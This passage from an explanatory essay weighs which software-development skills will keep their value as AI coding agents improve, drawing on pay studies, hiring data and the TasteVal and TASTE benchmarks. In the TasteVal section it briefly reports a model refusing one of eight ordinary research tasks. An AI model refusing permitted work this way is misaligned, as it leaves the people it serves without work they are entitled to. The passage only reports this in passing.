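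Deming and Noray use a simple model to show how turnover in job tasks affects pay. A worker's earnings in year *t* of a career are *w*(*H* + (*t* − 1)*a*)(1 − *Δ*)^(*t*−1), where *w* is the pay rate in that career, *H* is what the worker learned at university, *a* is what they learn each year on the job, and *Δ* is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose two careers have the same *H* and *a*. The fast-changing one pays 40 percent more at the start, but 5 percent of its tasks are new each year, compared with 2 percent in the other. Ten years later, the fast-changing career pays only 3 percent more.

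Actual pay followed the same pattern, but the change was smaller. Early in their careers, computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 percent more than the comparison group of other graduates, and at age 50 they earned 33 percent more. These figures compare people of different ages between 2009 and 2017 rather than following the same people through their careers. The share of these graduates working in computing or engineering also fell, from 59 percent at age 26 to 41 percent at age 50, mostly because more of them worked in management in other fields.

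### Do technical skills have a half-life?

A popular claim is that skills have a half-life of about five years, and technical skills only two and a half. Engineers were already discussing the half-life of a degree in the 1960s. Business writers repeat the current numbers from one another's articles, usually without giving data or defining what has halved, and no published measurement seems to support them.

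Deming and Noray's data are a fair test of the claim that demand for a skill halves every five years, or every two and a half. At those rates, demand in 2019 would have been 19 percent or 4 percent of its 2007 level, and the skill would have counted as obsolete either way. Since an average advertisement lists nine skills, almost every computing advertisement from 2007 should then have named at least one skill that was obsolete by 2019, but 84 percent named none. Most skills therefore lasted longer than the claim allows, though the data can't show how much longer. The data also cover only skill names, so they miss changes within a skill, such as the parts of Java in 2019 that a Java programmer of 2007 had never seen.

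An earlier draft of the same study, Deming and Noray's *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, comes closest to documenting a half-life. It reported that the extra pay from applied science and technology degrees fell by more than half in the first decade of work. The published article reports a much smaller fall, from 45 to 33 percent. It finds a halving, from about 40 to 20 percent within a decade, only for people in technical jobs whose degrees were in other subjects.

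Computing jobs add new skills faster than they drop old ones. Over twelve years before language models, nearly half of these jobs added a new skill, while one in six dropped an old one. Programmers also don't necessarily suffer much when a skill becomes obsolete. Deming and Noray cite a study of Flash, which found that after Apple stopped supporting it, demand for the skill fell quickly, but programmers' wages did not suffer because they soon learned something else.

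In Westby and colleagues' data, the share of developer job advertisements naming AI or machine learning rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year between 2022 and 2024, almost exactly the rate for technical jobs between 2007 and 2019. Coding agents came later, so turnover may be faster now, but nobody has yet repeated the full comparison.

### The skills most often called safe

The evidence of falling value is clearest for writing routine code to someone else's design. This was the main work of computer programmers, whose numbers fell sharply, and it is what AI agents do best. There is less agreement about which skills will replace it. *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025) recommends skill with AI tools, deep knowledge of software engineering, and some knowledge of neighbouring fields. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering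 via Syllabus Analysis* (2026) notes that many of the skills developers need date from before generative AI. Such lists are mostly based on the opinions of developers and teachers. There are no good estimates of how much each skill adds to pay, so the evidence below is mostly indirect.

**Checking and reviewing code.** Few developers trust AI-written code without checking it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, though a smaller share of the total. But AI tools took over much of the reviewing there, and about a third of changes had no human reviewer. Reviewing will keep its value where mistakes are expensive, as in a payment system, and probably lose it elsewhere.

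**System design.** Demand for people with ten or more years' experience is consistent with design gaining value, because senior developers do most of it. The junior developers in Brazil who handed routine code to AI also left decisions about architecture to people. But experienced developers have many skills besides design, and firms can ask for more experience when plenty of experienced people are looking for work. Much everyday design involves choosing among well-known components, such as databases, and a model trained on text about all of them should do this well, so design for unusual constraints looks safer.

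**Debugging in large old systems.** AI helps least here. In He and colleagues' study, it raised output much less in older code repositories than in new ones, and the developers it slowed down in METR's trial also worked on large, mature projects. If juniors who lean on AI learn less about debugging, as the experiments suggest, skilled debuggers may become scarce. But agents can read a million lines of code in a way no newcomer can, and METR's later experiment suggested that AI saved time even for the developers it had slowed down. Old systems also get replaced eventually, which can leave experts in them with skills that are little in demand, as happened to Solaris specialists.

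**Security.** The evidence is thinnest for this skill. BLS analysts think insecure AI-written code may create work for security analysts, which is plausible because the number of code changes that nobody reads is growing quickly. But a computer can check whether an attack on a program works, and agents do best on problems with answers that can be checked this way. Finding known types of fault is therefore likely to become cheap. Deciding which of a clinic's staff may see which patients' records will still need someone who understands the clinic and can be held responsible.

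**Knowledge of the customer's field.** In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, knowing the subject helped more than being a programmer. Pay data from before AI are consistent with this. Deming and Noray found that computer science and engineering graduates who worked outside technical occupations saw their pay advantage grow with age, while the advantage of working in a technical job shrank. Able people are more likely to leave technical jobs, which may explain part of this pay pattern.

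The Claude result is also unfavorable to programmers, because an office manager who uses an agent to build a clinic's reports already knows the clinic. Learning about clinics helps a programmer most with systems that are too large or risky for the clinic's staff to build.

### TasteVal, a test of judgement

Many people who expect AI to write all the code still expect human judgement to last. Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) notes that some AI optimists and some critics argue that "taste" can't be taught to a machine. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of that claim in October in *TasteVal*. They divide a researcher's taste into picking problems worth solving, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and they measured only the last two.

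Each of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks sets an open-ended problem in AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on, with a numerical score for the result. The person or model being tested describes each experiment in words instead of writing code. A separate coding agent runs the experiment on a single AI chip, and the person or model reads its report and decides what to try next. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to study the field first. At least two experts attempted each task without AI help in planning, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

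The multiplier compares how much computing an expert and a model need to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert reached in 40 gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task and got 2.25 on the seven it attempted. A run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, ignoring computing time, have doubled about every 15 months. So models have improved much faster at reaching an expert's result efficiently than at going far beyond it.

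The best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in 540 submissions by 18 models. They found none in the experts' submissions either, 72 percent of which combined published ideas.

This carries over well to ordinary software problems that have a clear score and quick feedback, such as making a slow web page load faster, but most of a developer's decisions have neither. For example, nobody can score the clinic's reminder system within an hour, and a poor choice about where to store patients' consent may go unnoticed for three years.

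Jaffe and Sherburn tried something closer to this on four tasks by hiding how they would score the result. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and that of an older model fell by a similar proportion, although with so few tasks the drops could be due to chance. If vague goals halve a model's efficiency, that is a real handicap, but it equals about three months of progress at the recent pace. Some judgements can't be checked for a long time, which makes it hard to train a model on them and hard to trust it with them. This is a better reason to expect a skill to last than "AI can't do judgement", which is a poor one given how quickly models are improving.

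### Deciding what to build

TasteVal gave everyone the problem to solve, so it doesn't directly test the skill of choosing one. The nearest test is TASTE, a separate set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals in which a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with the preferred answer about 77 percent of the time, and models do worse. However, in the online discussion of *TASTE*, the researchers confirmed that the raters' agreement exceeded chance only after they had discussed their scores, which the models could not do. If experts hardly agree on which project is better, employers will struggle to identify good judgement and pay for it.

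Hiring is some evidence that this skill is gaining value. Rachitsky reports that openings for product managers, who decide what a software team should build, have grown by 56 percent since the start of 2023, compared with 43 percent for engineers. Their share of hires among five core product roles rose from 16 percent in 2021 to 21 percent. But the number of hires was flat or falling for all five roles, so product managers have mostly lost less than others. The many new apps that hardly anyone uses also suggest that knowing what people want is scarcer than being able to build it.

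### Directing AI agents

Employers say they want developers who can direct AI agents, and job titles that mention AI accounted for more than a third of the past year's growth in developer advertisements. Directing agents is also the skill most likely to become too common to be a job, as prompt engineering did. It takes less skill as agents get better at handling vague requests, and whatever a developer learns about one tool may be out of date within a year.

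In TasteVal, every participant's task was to direct a coding agent, and the best model did this more efficiently than the experts. TasteVal compares people alone with a model alone, and a person working with a model might beat both. Still, someone who plans a career managing agents should expect to compete with agents for that job.

The last column of the table gives a rough probability, for each skill, that a developer who is good at it will earn clearly more in 2031 than a similar developer who is not.

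| Skill | Evidence for | Evidence against | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the customer's field | Subject experts do better with agents; technical graduates in other fields kept gaining | Customers can build simple software themselves | 70% |
| Judgement about what to build | Product managers' share of hiring is up; agents do worse on open-ended work | Models are improving quickly at related judgements; hard for employers to recognise | 65% |
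| Checking and reviewing code | Far more code to check; little trust in AI's code | AI reviews most changes at one company; human review is getting thinner | 60% |
| System design | Demand has moved towards experienced developers | Experience is a loose stand-in for design; standard choices are easy for AI | 60% |
| Debugging in large old systems | AI has helped least there; fewer juniors may be learning it | Agents read large codebases quickly; old systems get replaced | 60% |
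| Security | More code that nobody has read | Computers can check many of the answers; little direct evidence | 55% |
| Directing AI agents | Employers advertise for it | Prompt engineering; a model directed an agent better than experts did | 35% |
| Writing routine code to a given design | Employers still name programming languages in junior advertisements | Agents do it best; the occupation built on it has shrunk | 15% |
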